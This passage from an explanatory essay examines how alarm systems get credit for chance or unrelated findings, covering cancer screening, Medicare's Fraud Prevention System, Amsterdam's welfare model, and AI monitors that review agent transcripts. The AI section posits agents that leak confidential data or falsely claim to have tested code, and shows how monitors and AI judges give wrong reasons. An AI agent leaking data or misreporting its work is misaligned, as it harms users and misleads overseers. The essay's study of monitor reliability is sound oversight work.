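The trial's figures suggest that chance detections were rare. The test detected 173 cancers, a recall of 39.3%, so about 440 participants must have been diagnosed with cancer within the year. Among the other participants, 114 (about 0.36%) tested positive. If unrelated causes produced positive results at the same rate in people with cancer, they would account for fewer than two of the 173 detections. The test therefore probably did detect most of the 15 or so cancers found in unexpected places, but gave the wrong location.

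This estimate could be too low, because doctors examined people with positive tests more thoroughly than everyone else and may have found cancers that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. In 63 people, the examination guided by the predicted location found no cancer. A PET/CT scan, which can cover most of the body, then found cancer in seven of them. But even if all seven were coincidences, excluding them would lower the precision only from 60.3% to 57.8%.

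The definition of the target matters at least as much as the location. Of the 173 cancers, 22 were recurrences of an earlier cancer. Recurrences are worth finding, but if the target is a *new* cancer, only the other 151 count, and the precision is 52.6%.

The NHS-Galleri trial enrolled 142,942 people, and its main goal was to reduce diagnoses of 12 cancers at stages III and IV, the two most advanced. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reported that this reduction was not statistically significant, although there were fewer stage IV diagnoses. If longer follow-up shows that Galleri reduces deaths, false alarms could explain little of the difference. About 0.45% of people without cancer tested positive in each round, so at most about 1.4% had a false alarm over three rounds. In Minnesota's annual group, by contrast, more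 than a third had a colonoscopy.

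## What do fraud flags get credit for?

Doctors who follow up a positive blood test can usually establish whether the patient has cancer, but fraud is harder to confirm because it depends on what somebody knew. Two clinics can send in the same false bill, one to steal and the other because a clerk picked the wrong code. An investigator who suspects theft can often prove that the bill was wrong without proving that anyone lied, and the fraud flag may then get credit for finding an honest mistake.

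### Fraud, error and improper payment

In a hypothetical case, software flags a clinic because it bills for far more long consultations than similar clinics do. Investigators ask for the patient records for 30 of the bills. They may discover that the consultations never happened, that a clerk mistakenly coded short consultations as long ones, or that the consultations took place as billed but the doctor forgot to sign the notes. Only the first looks like fraud, but the insurer may demand its money back in all three.

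In Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older and disabled people, the difference between fraud and improper payment is legal. The government often prosecutes fraud under the False Claims Act, which covers people who *knowingly* submit a false claim, according to GAO's *CMS's Use of Data Analytics to Identify and Prevent Fraud* (2026). An improper payment is any payment that fails to meet the programme's requirements. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, includes underpayments and cases in which reviewers lacked the information to decide. CMS says its improper payment figures do not measure fraud, according to MyChesCo's *CMS Reports Billions in Improper Payments, But Says Most Are Paperwork Errors*.

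Improper payments made up 6.55% of spending in traditional Medicare in fiscal 2025, or $28.8 billion, according to MedPAC (2026), a commission that advises Congress. Most of the errors came from insufficient documentation.

This makes the background rate high. If 6.55% of every provider's claims were improper and the errors were independent, a reviewer who checked ten claims from a randomly chosen provider would find at least one improper claim 49% of the time. Checking 30 claims would raise that to 87%. The real figures will differ, because 6.55% is a share of dollars, not claims, and some providers make many more mistakes than others. But even an alarm that picked providers at random would lead to many repayments.

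### How Medicare's system raises an alarm

The Small Business Jobs Act of 2010 required the government to use predictive software to find improper Medicare claims and stop the payments. CMS launched the Fraud Prevention System on June 30, 2011. It checks every claim before payment in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly.

CMS's *Report to Congress Fraud Prevention System First Implementation Year* (2012) describes four types of model. Some apply fixed rules based on known kinds of fraud. Anomaly models compare a provider's billing with its own past and with similar providers. Predictive models search for features that known fraudsters had in common, and network models search for links between suspects. At the end of 2015, 46 of the 89 models were anomaly models, 30 were rule-based, nine were predictive and four were network models. CMS now uses hundreds.

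The system gives each provider a risk score and sends leads to private contractors that CMS pays to investigate fraud. The contractors sort through the leads and open a case if they suspect fraud. They may then interview patients, visit the premises and read medical records. Depending on what they find, they can refer the case to law enforcement or recommend that CMS suspend payments, reclaim money or remove the provider from Medicare. CMS officials told GAO that their agency has no authority to deny a claim based on data analysis alone.

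A lead is an alarm, but descriptions of the system differ on what it is meant to detect. The system is named after fraud, CMS says it looks for "fraud, waste, and abuse", and the law that created it refers to improper claims. The clinic's unsigned notes are an incidental finding if the target is fraud, but they may be what the system is meant to find if the target is improper claims.

Some cases are fairly clear. In 2023 and 2024, 15 suppliers allegedly tried to bill Medicare for more than $4 billion of urinary catheters that patients neither needed nor received. CMS says it stopped over 99% of the payments by suspending them. Such a scheme would produce a sudden jump in billing, so an alarm about the jump would have correctly pointed to fraud.

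Official outcomes often don't show clearly whether a provider committed fraud. CMS can suspend a provider's payments because of a credible allegation of fraud or reliable evidence of overpayment. In 2025 it investigated 7,701 providers for potential fraud and imposed 537 suspensions, according to its *Crushing Fraud Annual Report*. Without the grounds for each suspension, nobody can use the number of suspensions to calculate what share of the investigated providers committed fraud.

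### The first year's results

In its first year, the system produced leads for 536 new investigations and added information to 511 that contractors had already opened. So in almost half of these 1,047 investigations, somebody suspected the provider before the system flagged them, though the system's leads may still have been correct and useful.

CMS estimated that the system saved $115.4 million, or $3.33 for every dollar it cost. However, $68.2 million of this was the estimated value of unresolved cases that contractors had referred to law enforcement. Without those cases, the savings fall to $1.36 per dollar.

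The law required the inspector general of CMS's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), to check the figures. The inspector general's report, *The Department of Health and Human Services Has Implemented Predictive Analytics Technologies*, concluded that the department had not fully met the law's requirements for reporting savings. The auditors could not determine whether the first-year figures were accurate. Among other gaps, CMS did not track which recoveries began with the system's leads.

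One of that year's success stories shows how little a record can reveal about the alarm. The system flagged a provider with "suspicious attributes", and investigators found that the provider was ineligible to enrol in Medicare. They then looked for providers with similar characteristics and found what seemed to be a wider scheme. In response, CMS began automatically blocking certain claims, which it expected to prevent $11.1 million in payments. This work was valuable, but CMS does not specify whether the attributes concerned enrolment, which would make the ineligibility the target, or odd billing, which would make it an incidental finding.

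### Full credit for a partial contribution

HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Performance Measures* (2017) describes the written rules for crediting the system that CMS sent its contractors in June 2014. If a lead started an investigation, or corroborated, added to or sped up an existing one, contractors had to credit the system with all the savings. They also had to classify the investigation as the system's own, even if it was unrelated to the models that had flagged the provider.

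Suppose a model flags an ambulance company for billing implausibly long journeys. Investigators find that the journeys were real but that some patients could have walked to the hospital, and Medicare reclaims $200,000. Under these rules, the system would get credit for the full $200,000, although the flag was wrong about the distances.

Contractors also credited the system when its lead had contributed nothing. In one case, a contractor opened an investigation based on its own data analysis. While action against the provider was under way, an analyst noticed that the system had also produced a lead about the provider and added that lead to the file. The contractor then attributed all $981,000 of the savings to the system.

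The inspector general refused to certify savings of this kind. The table shows the remaining savings in millions of dollars for the system's second year (October 2012 to September 2013) and third year (2014).

| | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Savings that contractors credited to the system | 299 | 586 |
| Savings certified by the inspector general | 211 | 454 |
| Savings that the government could expect to keep | 54 | 133 |

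A quarter of the $885 million that contractors reported over the two years failed the test in the second row, which required only that a lead had contributed to the action against the provider. In one investigation, the system identified two suspicious providers besides those that other sources had found, and the resulting action saved $16 million. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Fraud Prevention System Increased Recovery and Prevention of Improper Medicare Payments* (2015) certified the whole amount because there was no way to divide it between the sources.

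The auditors also did not test whether each lead's suspicion was correct. A lead about consultations that never took place can contribute to a repayment over unsigned notes, and that repayment would still count toward the certified total. The $665 million total is therefore an upper limit on what the system's correct fraud suspicions contributed, and the true figure could be much lower.

CMS officials said they had told contractors to reclassify the savings that failed, but some contractors said they had received no such instruction. CMS issued clearer rules in April 2016 and reported that wrong attributions then "dropped dramatically".

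Contractors may still have had a reason to credit the system generously. It was the primary source of 22% of their investigations in 2016, but new contracts required them to draw 45% of new investigations from it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS data analytics software accounts for 22% of fraud investigations*. A contractor short of its quota could start more investigations from the system's leads, or attach a lead to an investigation it was going to open anyway.

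### Identified and adjusted savings

The last row of the table concerns the difference between what CMS calls "identified savings", the full amount at stake, and "adjusted savings", the part it can reasonably expect to recover or prevent. Over the two years, adjusted savings were about $187 million, or 28% of the certified amount. In the third year, the system returned $9.70 in identified savings for every dollar spent, or $2.84 in adjusted savings.

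CMS said it would keep basing decisions about expanding the system mainly on identified savings, arguing that recovery depends on many other processes and that the system has benefits that are hard to quantify. The first argument is reasonable for judging an alarm, since software can correctly identify a thief who has already spent the money. The inspector general replied, also correctly, that identified savings are not a true return on investment. The two sides were partly arguing about the separate questions of how well the system finds suspects and how much money it brings in.

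The gap was widest for money that Medicare had already paid out. The HHS Office of Inspector General's 2019 *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Its Processes* investigated why the government expected to get back so little of it.

| Second and third years combined | Identified | Expected back | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpayments | $170.4 million | $26.6 million | 16% |
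| Referrals to law enforcement | $215.5 million | $12.7 million | 6% |
| Total | $385.9 million | $39.2 million | 10% |

Some providers had closed, run out of money or disappeared by the time anyone asked for repayment. Others appealed. One provider persuaded officials to reduce a $5.5 million overpayment by $3.8 million, but CMS reported the original amount as identified savings.

Contractors also had no standard method for valuing a referral to law enforcement. One contractor suspected a provider that had received about $970,000 for patient consultations over three years. An earlier, limited review had rejected 65% of the provider's consultation claims, so the contractor valued the referral at 65% of that total, or $630,000. After law enforcement declined the case, the contractor examined it more closely and found about $4,000 in overpayments. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that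 CMS had counted the full $630,000.

A case recorded as an overpayment may have begun with a correct fraud alarm, or with a false one that turned up a small error. Criminal and civil fraud cases require stronger evidence than an administrative demand for repayment, so investigators who still believe there was fraud may demand only repayment.

For the same reason, judging models by the money recovered could reward the wrong ones. Suppose model A finds ten fraudsters who took $1 million each, and Medicare recovers 6% of the total, or $600,000. Model B finds ten hospitals that each made $100,000 of honest billing errors. The hospitals are still in business, and Medicare recovers 90%, or $900,000. Model B would score higher, although it found no fraud. Counting the future payments that CMS prevents by expelling fraudsters would help model A. Estimates of these prevented payments made up $75.2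 million of the $133.2 million in adjusted savings in the third year.

Since the 2017 fiscal year, CMS has included the system's adjusted savings in wider totals. This fixed the overstatement, but the inspector general noted that it also made the system itself harder for outsiders to evaluate. Overpayments remain difficult to recover. Fierce Healthcare's *Trump admin blocks over $1.6B in potentially fraudulent Medicare lab payments* reports that CMS has identified $1.8 billion in Medicare overpayments so far in the 2026 fiscal year and collected $378 million.

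### How CMS chose which models to keep

CMS could not use either kind of savings to tell which of its models worked, because the original system could not trace savings back to a model. Instead, CMS calculated the share of each model's leads that contractors ruled "suspect".

A contractor labeled a lead "suspect new" if it opened an investigation, "suspect existing" if it was already investigating the provider, and "not suspect" if it closed the lead without an investigation. The label recorded whether an investigation existed, so a lead could be labeled suspect before anyone had found anything. The HHS Office of Inspector General pointed out that a high number of suspect leads might be poor evidence of a model's worth, since not all of them resulted in action.

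Counting "suspect existing" leads as successes can also make a useless model score higher than a useful one. A model that produced 100 leads, all about providers already under investigation, would score 100% without identifying any new suspects. A second model that produced 100 leads about unknown providers, 40 of whom turned out to merit an investigation, would score 40%. CMS also asked contractors for their opinions, and these were the main reason it retired 26 models in the first three years. Experienced investigators might well have noticed that the first model was useless despite its perfect score.

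In March 2017 CMS launched a new version of the system, which can link each action against a provider to the model that produced the lead. GAO reports that CMS now uses these data to decide which models to update or retire. This is a clear improvement, because a model has to lead to more than an open file. But the ambulance company's repayment would still count in favour of the model that was wrong about the distances, unless somebody also compared the reason for the lead with the reason for the action.

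### Amsterdam's "investigation-worthy" label

Amsterdam tried to avoid many of the problems that had made welfare algorithms notorious. Its Smart Check model scored applications for welfare benefits and sent the doubtful ones to an investigator. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those it investigated, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. It gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that was also investigating Rotterdam's welfare model. Lighthouse Reports published the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

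The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. It was trained on the results of past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", not whether it was fraudulent. It was meant to replicate the first check by city staff, who looked for applications that contained mistakes and passed the worrying ones to an investigator.

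An application can be worth investigating for many reasons. Suppose an applicant forgets to mention an old savings account with €40 in it. An investigator might consider this useful to find, because the form was wrong, or a waste of time, because the applicant is still entitled to the benefit. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. A model trained on such labels may become good at predicting what investigators consider worth their time, which could include fraud, honest mistakes and cases that only looked odd.

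More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, while the city's staff flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients. The training data came from past investigations, so they covered people someone had already picked out. TSA's database of referred passengers had the same limitation.

Such data can make a model look accurate. Lighthouse Reports gives enough figures about the original model for readers to calculate how often a random choice from the same cases would have been right.

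| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share of flags that were right | 60% | 67% |
| Share right if chosen at random | 47% | 60% |

The model's flags were right most of the time, but only 1.3 times as often as random selection for Dutch applicants and 1.1 times as often for the others. If only 7% of applications had warranted investigation and the model had made errors at the same rates, 9% to 11% of its flags would have been right. The 7% is an assumption, since staff may have flagged some applications needlessly and missed others.

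The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, so the city reweighted the training cases until most of this gap disappeared.

The city then used the model on all new applications from June to August 2023. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and investigators were about as likely to find applications worth investigating as under the old process. The bias also reversed, and Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be investigated needlessly. The city shelved the project that November. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which is unsurprising for a model trained on data with so many positive cases. A higher threshold could have reduced the number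 of investigations, but it would not have made clear what the label meant.

The meaning of the label also affects the test for bias. The city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, which depends on which flags count as wrong. Suppose the model flags 100 people in each of two equally large groups, and 30 of those flagged in each group have concealed income. Another 10 of those flagged in the first group and 40 in the second have made only trivial mistakes on the form. If a trivial mistake makes a flag correct, the model wrongly flagged 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second. If it doesn't, the model wrongly flagged 70 in each.

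### Tax audits and money-laundering alerts

A tax return has many lines, so an audit prompted by one can easily find a problem in another. The US Internal Revenue Service classifies an audit as "no change" if the tax owed stays the same. By that measure, an audit is productive if any item on the return leads the examiner to change the tax, even if a different item prompted the audit.

Suppose software flags 100 returns for inflated charitable donations. Examiners find inflated donations on 20 of them. On another 30, they find only something else, such as interest the taxpayer forgot to declare, and on the remaining 50 they find nothing. The no-change rate is 50%, so half of the audits were productive, but target precision is 20%. An examiner's file normally lists each adjustment, so a tax authority that also records why it selected each return can tell which audits found the suspected problem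 and which found only something else. Some tax authorities also carry out random audits, which can supply the background rate.

Banks face a similar problem with money laundering. Their software raises alerts about patterns such as repeated cash deposits just below $10,000, the amount above which American banks must report a cash transaction. If an employee looks into an alert and finds suspicious activity, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the government. A common measure of alert quality is the share that lead to a report.

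The report describes whatever the employee found suspicious. Suppose the deposits turn out to be a small restaurant's takings, but the employee notices that a relative has been emptying the owner's savings account. The bank should report this, and the measure will count the alert as productive even though the suspicion of laundering was unfounded. The report form has categories for different kinds of activity, so a bank can compare the category it selects with the rule that raised the alert.

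Even when the two match, the report records only that the bank was suspicious. Like a "suspect" ruling in Medicare, it can show that a person agreed with the software's flag, but not that anybody laundered money.

### Does it matter, if the money comes back?

Agencies can reply that recovering any improper payment serves the programme's purpose. A dollar recovered from a careless hospital is worth as much to Medicare as one recovered from a thief, and the 2010 law required the government to look for improper claims, not only fraud. This is a good answer to the objection that a repayment is worthless because the original suspicion was wrong.

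It works best when the question is whether a whole programme is worth its cost and the money is actually recovered. Even then, the amount recovered should be compared with what the same effort would have recovered otherwise. If the Fraud Prevention System returns $2.84 per dollar spent and reviews of randomly chosen providers would return $2.00, the system's choice of providers adds only $0.84. In the third year, the department did not compare the system with any similar technology, saying that comparable programmes were difficult to identify.

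The reply is weaker as a defence of a particular fraud model. If most of the model's successes are unsigned notes, CMS could probably find them more cheaply with ordinary claim reviews, or prevent them by teaching providers how to complete their paperwork. CMS would still need a way to find fraudsters, who can do harm that a dollar count leaves out. The first-year report to Congress describes a dermatologist who performed unnecessary surgery on patients to bill for it and reused sutures from one patient to the next.

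Investigations also burden the people under suspicion. In Amsterdam, investigators could demand an applicant's bank statements and visit their home. Recovering €40 is a gain for a city, but it would be hard to justify such a visit on that basis alone.

The reply fails altogether for some of the largest savings that CMS reports. CMS (2026) attributes 68% of the $41.9 billion in Medicare savings that it claimed for the 2025 fiscal year to "cost avoidance", which includes automatic denials and the removal of providers from the programme. The first-year report counted the savings from removing a provider as the estimated amount that Medicare would have paid it over the next 12 months. That is a fair estimate if the provider was billing for imaginary patients. But CMS can also deactivate a provider for reporting a change in its enrolment details too late. If fraud investigators look into an honest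 clinic that bills $1 million a year, and CMS deactivates it over late paperwork, the same method would count up to $1 million as saved. The clinic's patients would still need treatment, and Medicare would pay another clinic to provide it.

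## Are AI monitors right for the reasons they give?

Fraud software often gives an investigator only a score and a provider's name. An AI model that monitors another AI model can also describe what it suspects in plain language. This should make false alarms easier to recognise, because a reviewer can compare the stated concern with what happened. But someone has to make that comparison, and a monitor can give a fluent but wrong explanation even when it has flagged a real problem.

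### From a transcript to a log entry

AI agents are models that carry out tasks such as repairing software or moving files, and each task leaves a transcript of what the agent wrote and did. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, AI companies use separate models, called monitors, to flag suspicious activity in their own agents' transcripts after the agents have acted. Human reviewers then judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond.

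OpenAI also monitors agents that outside developers build with its models. *Misalignment monitoring*, its technical guide for those developers, explains that the monitor looks for agents that may have misread their instructions when the consequences matter, such as when they transfer sensitive data or delete something. Developers can retrieve an alert that contains a type of concern, a reason, and reference numbers for finding the work in their own records.

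OpenAI warns that a flag means only that the agent's actions need review, not that the agent went against its instructions. The reason describes a category, not everything that happened, and it can be blank. The alerts are also not a complete history, so OpenAI tells developers to keep the records they need. A developer who wants to know how often the stated concern was correct must therefore record what each review found. If the reason is blank, the developer can compare the finding only with the type of concern.

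### One thousand alerts about leaks

Suppose a company's monitor raises 1,000 alerts in a year, all for suspected leaks of confidential data. A reviewer reads each transcript and logs the alert as either "confirmed misbehaviour" or "unfounded".

| What the reviewer finds | Alerts | Log entry | Was there a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leak of confidential data | 40 | Confirmed misbehaviour | Yes |
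| Other misconduct, such as a false claim to have tested some code | 160 | Confirmed misbehaviour | No |
| Nothing wrong | 800 | Unfounded | No |

The log lists 200 of the 1,000 alerts as confirmed, an any-finding rate of 20%. Only 40 of the alerts identified a real leak, so target precision is 4%. Reviewers found something else in 160 of the 960 false alarms, so u is about 17%. Those 160 alerts were wrong about the leak, but they make up four-fifths of the confirmed cases.

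A precision of 4% could still be excellent. If only one transcript in 10,000 contains a leak, the transcripts the monitor flags contain leaks 400 times as often as randomly chosen ones. The 20% figure would obscure this if the background rate were high, as it may well be for agents that take hundreds of actions per task. If each of 200 actions had an independent 0.1% chance of being objectionable, a reviewer would find something objectionable in 18% of randomly chosen transcripts.

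In ten of the 40 real leaks, the alert might have pointed to a harmless upload to the company's own server, while the reviewer found the real leak in an email 50 steps later. The log would not show that these were chance detections, even if it recorded both the suspected misconduct and the misconduct found. Only 30 of the 1,000 alerts, or 3%, would then have been right for the reason given.

### The right verdict about the wrong flaw

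Researchers can use repaired security flaws in software to check an AI model's reasons in detail. The repair and the discussion around it usually show what was wrong. If a model flags the old code as vulnerable, researchers can compare the cause it gives with the real one.

*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that stored the length of a message in a variable too small for messages over 64 kilobytes, so a long message could overrun the memory set aside for it. A language model classified the program as vulnerable, which most tests would count as correct. But its explanation was about a different line, which would be dangerous only if a message could be shorter than 12 bytes, and the program's messages were never that short.

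*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study used 114 publicly reported flaws for which human experts had checked the explanation of the cause. Each flaw supplied two test cases, the code before and after the repair. Ten language models judged all 228 cases twice, once with a basic prompt and once with a prompt that named the type of flaw to look for. Each time, the model had to give a verdict and a root cause.

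Another model, GPT-5, then compared the 4,560 stated causes with the checked explanations. It marked a cause as a mismatch if, for example, the cause named the wrong variable or function, left out an essential step, or was too general to be about that particular code.

Of the ten models' 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with reasoning that did not match. The share was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the type of flaw. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function but blamed the wrong command and called the flawed one "good practice". A programmer who relied on that report would probably have fixed the wrong line.

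Human experts checked 400 of GPT-5's decisions as a judge and disagreed with 9% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches. If the same error rates apply to the correct verdicts, about 29% of them have wrong reasons, so the correction makes little difference. GPT-5 had also helped write the explanations it used as the answer key. But when two experts worked out the causes of 100 flaws without seeing its explanations, they agreed with it every time.

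The 30.3% is a share of all correct verdicts, which must include some that repaired code was safe. Ten models judging 114 flawed programs can raise at most 1,140 correct alarms per prompt, but the study counted 1,172 correct verdicts with the basic prompt alone. The share of correct alarms with wrong reasons may be higher or lower than 30.3%, and it varies greatly between models. With the basic prompt, the small model Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80% of the flawed programs but identified the right cause in fewer than 10% of all the flawed programs, so more than seven-eighths of its correct alarms gave the wrong cause.

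Most of the wrong explanations came from misreading the code or from faulty logic, such as ignoring a safety check elsewhere in the program. Fewer invented something, such as a variable that didn't exist. A reviewer who checks only that the quoted code is real would therefore miss most of the errors.

If a model flagged repaired code but raised a concern unrelated to the repaired flaw, Lu and colleagues' scoring rules could count the answer as a correct "safe" verdict instead of a false alarm. They argued that such an answer might show a sophisticated understanding of the code. This rule does not affect the 30.3%, and only 14 of the 400 answers that experts checked were of this kind. But if a monitor were scored the same way, a false alarm could count as a success because it raised an unrelated concern.

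### Do sound reasons go with right verdicts?

The newest models in that study date from 2025. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, October 2026) reports an audit that included newer ones. It covered mistakes in how programs manage memory and other resources, such as using a piece of memory after releasing it.

Each model filled in a structured record instead of writing free text. The model had to list the relevant variables and operations, trace what happened to them along each path through the code, and give a verdict. Automatic checks then compared the record with the code and looked for contradictions within it. The table shows how often the records of six models failed each check.

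| What was wrong with the record | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing variables and operations | 51% | 48% |
| Reference to a path the record had not declared | 23% | 22% |
| Missing steps | 31% | 31% |
| Wrong account of what an operation did | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict that did not follow from the analysis | 64% | 59% |

The reasoning behind right verdicts contained errors about as often as the reasoning behind wrong ones. If the models had reached their verdicts by following the steps they wrote down, we would expect fewer errors behind the right ones. Perhaps the verdicts depended mostly on something else, such as whether the code looked dangerous. But the checks may also have picked up many errors that didn't matter, such as leaving out an operation unrelated to the flaw. We can't tell these explanations apart from the table alone.

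These percentages also measure something different from the 30.3%. A record can identify the right flaw but contain an error elsewhere, or it can be free of errors but describe a second flaw that nobody asked about. The paper's detailed results do not support a figure in its abstract that looks more comparable, which is that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The nearest figures in the results, 55% to 61%, are for how often models were wrong when they cited outside facts such as earlier bug reports, which most of the models hardly ever did.

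In a smaller part of the audit, two security experts reviewed free-text answers about 64 pairs of flawed and repaired functions, all with the same type of flaw. GPT-5.5 correctly classified 60% of the functions and wrongly flagged 49% of the repaired ones, which implies a recall of about 69% if any flag on a flawed function counts. Its recall was only 16% if the flag also had to name the correct type of flaw. Some of the functions may have contained other real flaws, and flags that identified those would be useful but still incidental.

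Checking an alert with several models may not help much. Of the 1,468 functions that all six models evaluated, 103 were safe functions that every model flagged. All six could flag the same safe function if they respond to the same misleading feature.

### Can another AI check the reasons?

Reading every transcript takes time, so a company may want an AI model to check whether the monitor's reason was right. In the study by Lu and colleagues, GPT-5 agreed with human experts about 95% of the time on this kind of work. A test published in November 2026 had a much worse result.

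In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a jury of three OpenAI models to grade security analyses by other AI models. The jurors received the code, the analyst's reasoning, its final answer and a reference answer. They judged whether a flaw existed, what type it was and whether an attacker could exploit it. The majority votes on these three points determined an overall grade of correct, partially correct or incorrect.

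The jury's grade matched the human grade on 42% of 59 analyses by one model. Grading every analysis as correct would have matched on 53%, but the difference is only about six analyses and may be chance. More worryingly, of the 34 analyses across three models that humans graded as incorrect, the jury gave that grade to only four.

In one case, an analysis warned that hidden null characters in a text could make the program set aside too little memory. The jury unanimously accepted this warning, but two human reviewers rejected it. The commands that measure the text and those that copy it all stop at the first null character, so the program would never copy more than it had measured.

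Some of the disagreement arose because the task was hard. Even the two humans agreed moderately, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But the jury's agreement with either of them was only about 0.15. When the researchers required the jury to quote evidence from the code for every condition, it went to the other extreme and accepted almost nothing.

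The AI judges in the two studies had different tasks, which may explain why the results are so far apart. GPT-5 only had to decide whether two short statements described the same cause, while the jury had to grade a whole analysis on three points and distinguish partial from complete success. An AI judge may therefore be good enough for a narrow comparison once a person has established what happened. When a monitor's log comes up for review, nobody has yet written that reference answer.

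### Alerts worth acting on

Reviewers can also confirm alerts that weren't strictly correct even when they haven't found an unrelated problem. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors product recommendations at a large American retailer. It looks for poor recommendations rather than misconduct by AI agents, but it works in much the same way as a monitor for misconduct. A language model scores how well each recommended product fits, raises an alert if the score is low, and gives a reason.

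Experts reviewed 116 of these alerts and judged 98 (84.5%) "actionable", but only 65 (56%) met the strict definition of a bad recommendation. The other 33 actionable alerts were borderline cases, which the experts thought deserved a look even if the recommendation wasn't clearly wrong. For example, the system has to recommend products that people buy together, and reasonable people can disagree about whether two products belong in the same basket.

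All 98 actionable alerts concerned the fit between products, which the monitor was checking, so the gap did not come from unrelated findings as it did in the invented log of leaks. But the choice between the two standards still changes the apparent precision by a factor of 1.5, and a reader who sees only "84.5% confirmed" can't tell which standard the experts applied. The 84.5% also counts alerts that deserved investigation whether or not the monitor gave the right reason for the poor fit.

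For a retailer, the looser standard makes sense because checking an alert takes little time. In one case, alerts about a children's board book drew attention to recommendations for an adult horror paperback and an adult romance novel. The stated concern was correct, and it also helped locate the fault, because the low scores were concentrated among products the system had added to fill empty places in the list.

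### Monitors that find something every time

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, give an example in which unrelated findings swamped the target. They built sets of accounting documents for 120 fictional manufacturers, then copied 100 of the sets and added one error to each copy, such as a wrong total. Eight monitors, which used fixed rules and statistics instead of a language model, watched an AI agent process all 220 sets.

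The monitors produced 10,453 findings, including some for every set with an added error and some for every clean set. If any finding counts as a catch, they caught 100% of the errors, but the researchers could not tell the two groups of sets apart. One monitor produced 10,057 of the findings, nearly all because the agent treated every document as an invoice, including bank statements and shipping papers.

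That defect was worth finding, and the researchers reasonably argue that engineers should fix it before expecting the system to notice a wrong total. Most of the researchers work for Reins AI, an AI company. The test used artificial documents and an agent with known defects, so other systems may behave differently. But without the clean versions, a developer could easily have mistaken this result for perfect detection.

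Even among the findings that the system ranked as critical, most resulted from a fault in the simulator, not in the agent. Of 243 such findings, 220 came from a monitor that reported missing documents. The monitor had correctly detected a discrepancy, but it arose because the simulator had counted stray computer files as documents.

### A scoring rule that rewards luck

A scoring rule can also give an alarm too much credit when the target is present. For years, researchers developing software to detect faults and attacks in streams of sensor readings used a rule called point adjustment. If a detector raises an alarm at any moment during an attack, the rule counts every moment of that attack as correctly detected.

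Gim and Min (2023) give a sensible reason for this in *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay function*: one alarm is enough to make an operator look, so a detector shouldn't lose marks for failing to repeat it every minute. But the rule applies this leniency only to correct alarms, and each false alarm still counts as a single moment.

Imagine 10,000 minutes of readings from a water plant, including one attack that lasts 500 minutes. A detector that raises alarms at random in 1% of minutes will raise about five during the attack and 95 at other times. Scored minute by minute, it has 5% precision and 1% recall. With point adjustment, the five alarms count as 500 correct minutes. Precision rises to 84% (500 out of 595) and recall to 100%. The F1 score, which combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from 0.02 to 0.91.

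The random detector is very unlikely to miss the attack completely. If θ is the chance that a given minute passes without an alarm and the attack lasts N minutes, the chance of at least one alarm during the attack is:

1 − θᴺ

With θ at 0.99 and N at 500, this probability is 99.3%. Longer attacks are easier to hit by luck, and each lucky hit earns more credit, because point adjustment counts one chance detection in a long attack as hundreds of successes.

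Gim and Min tried random alarms on three real datasets. They also tested their own replacement rule, which gives less credit the later an alarm comes in the attack. The table shows F1 scores under the milder of their two lateness penalties.

| Source of the data | Random, no adjustment | Random, point adjustment | Random, lateness penalty | Best trained detector, lateness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
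| Mars rover | 0.191 | 0.907 | 0.437 | 0.473 |
| Soil-moisture satellite | 0.227 | 0.618 | 0.454 | 0.352 |
| Water-treatment plant | 0.217 | 0.453 | 0.412 | 0.287 |

The near-perfect score appeared only in the rover data, but under point adjustment random alarms also beat two of the three trained detectors on the satellite data. The lateness penalty lowered the random scores, but random alarms still scored higher than every trained detector on two of the three datasets. On the water plant data, two of the trained detectors had scored 0.739 and 0.681 without any adjustment, far above the 0.217 for random alarms, so the lateness penalty reversed a ranking that had been right.

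Other researchers proposed different replacement measures, and *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested 11 of them on 250 series of readings, each with one anomaly. A measure failed on a series if a random detector scored at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors. When the random detector had only one try, no measure failed on more than 11% of the series.

The results changed when Lyu ran 41 skill-free attempts and kept only the best score. One measure then failed on 98% of the series, and several others failed on 60% or more. Most measures based on precision and recall failed on only 6% to 14%. Lyu recommends that researchers report a single run or disclose how many they tried. The same advice would apply to a company that tests 41 versions of a monitor and publishes the confirmation rate of the best one.

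### A benchmark that ignores the reason

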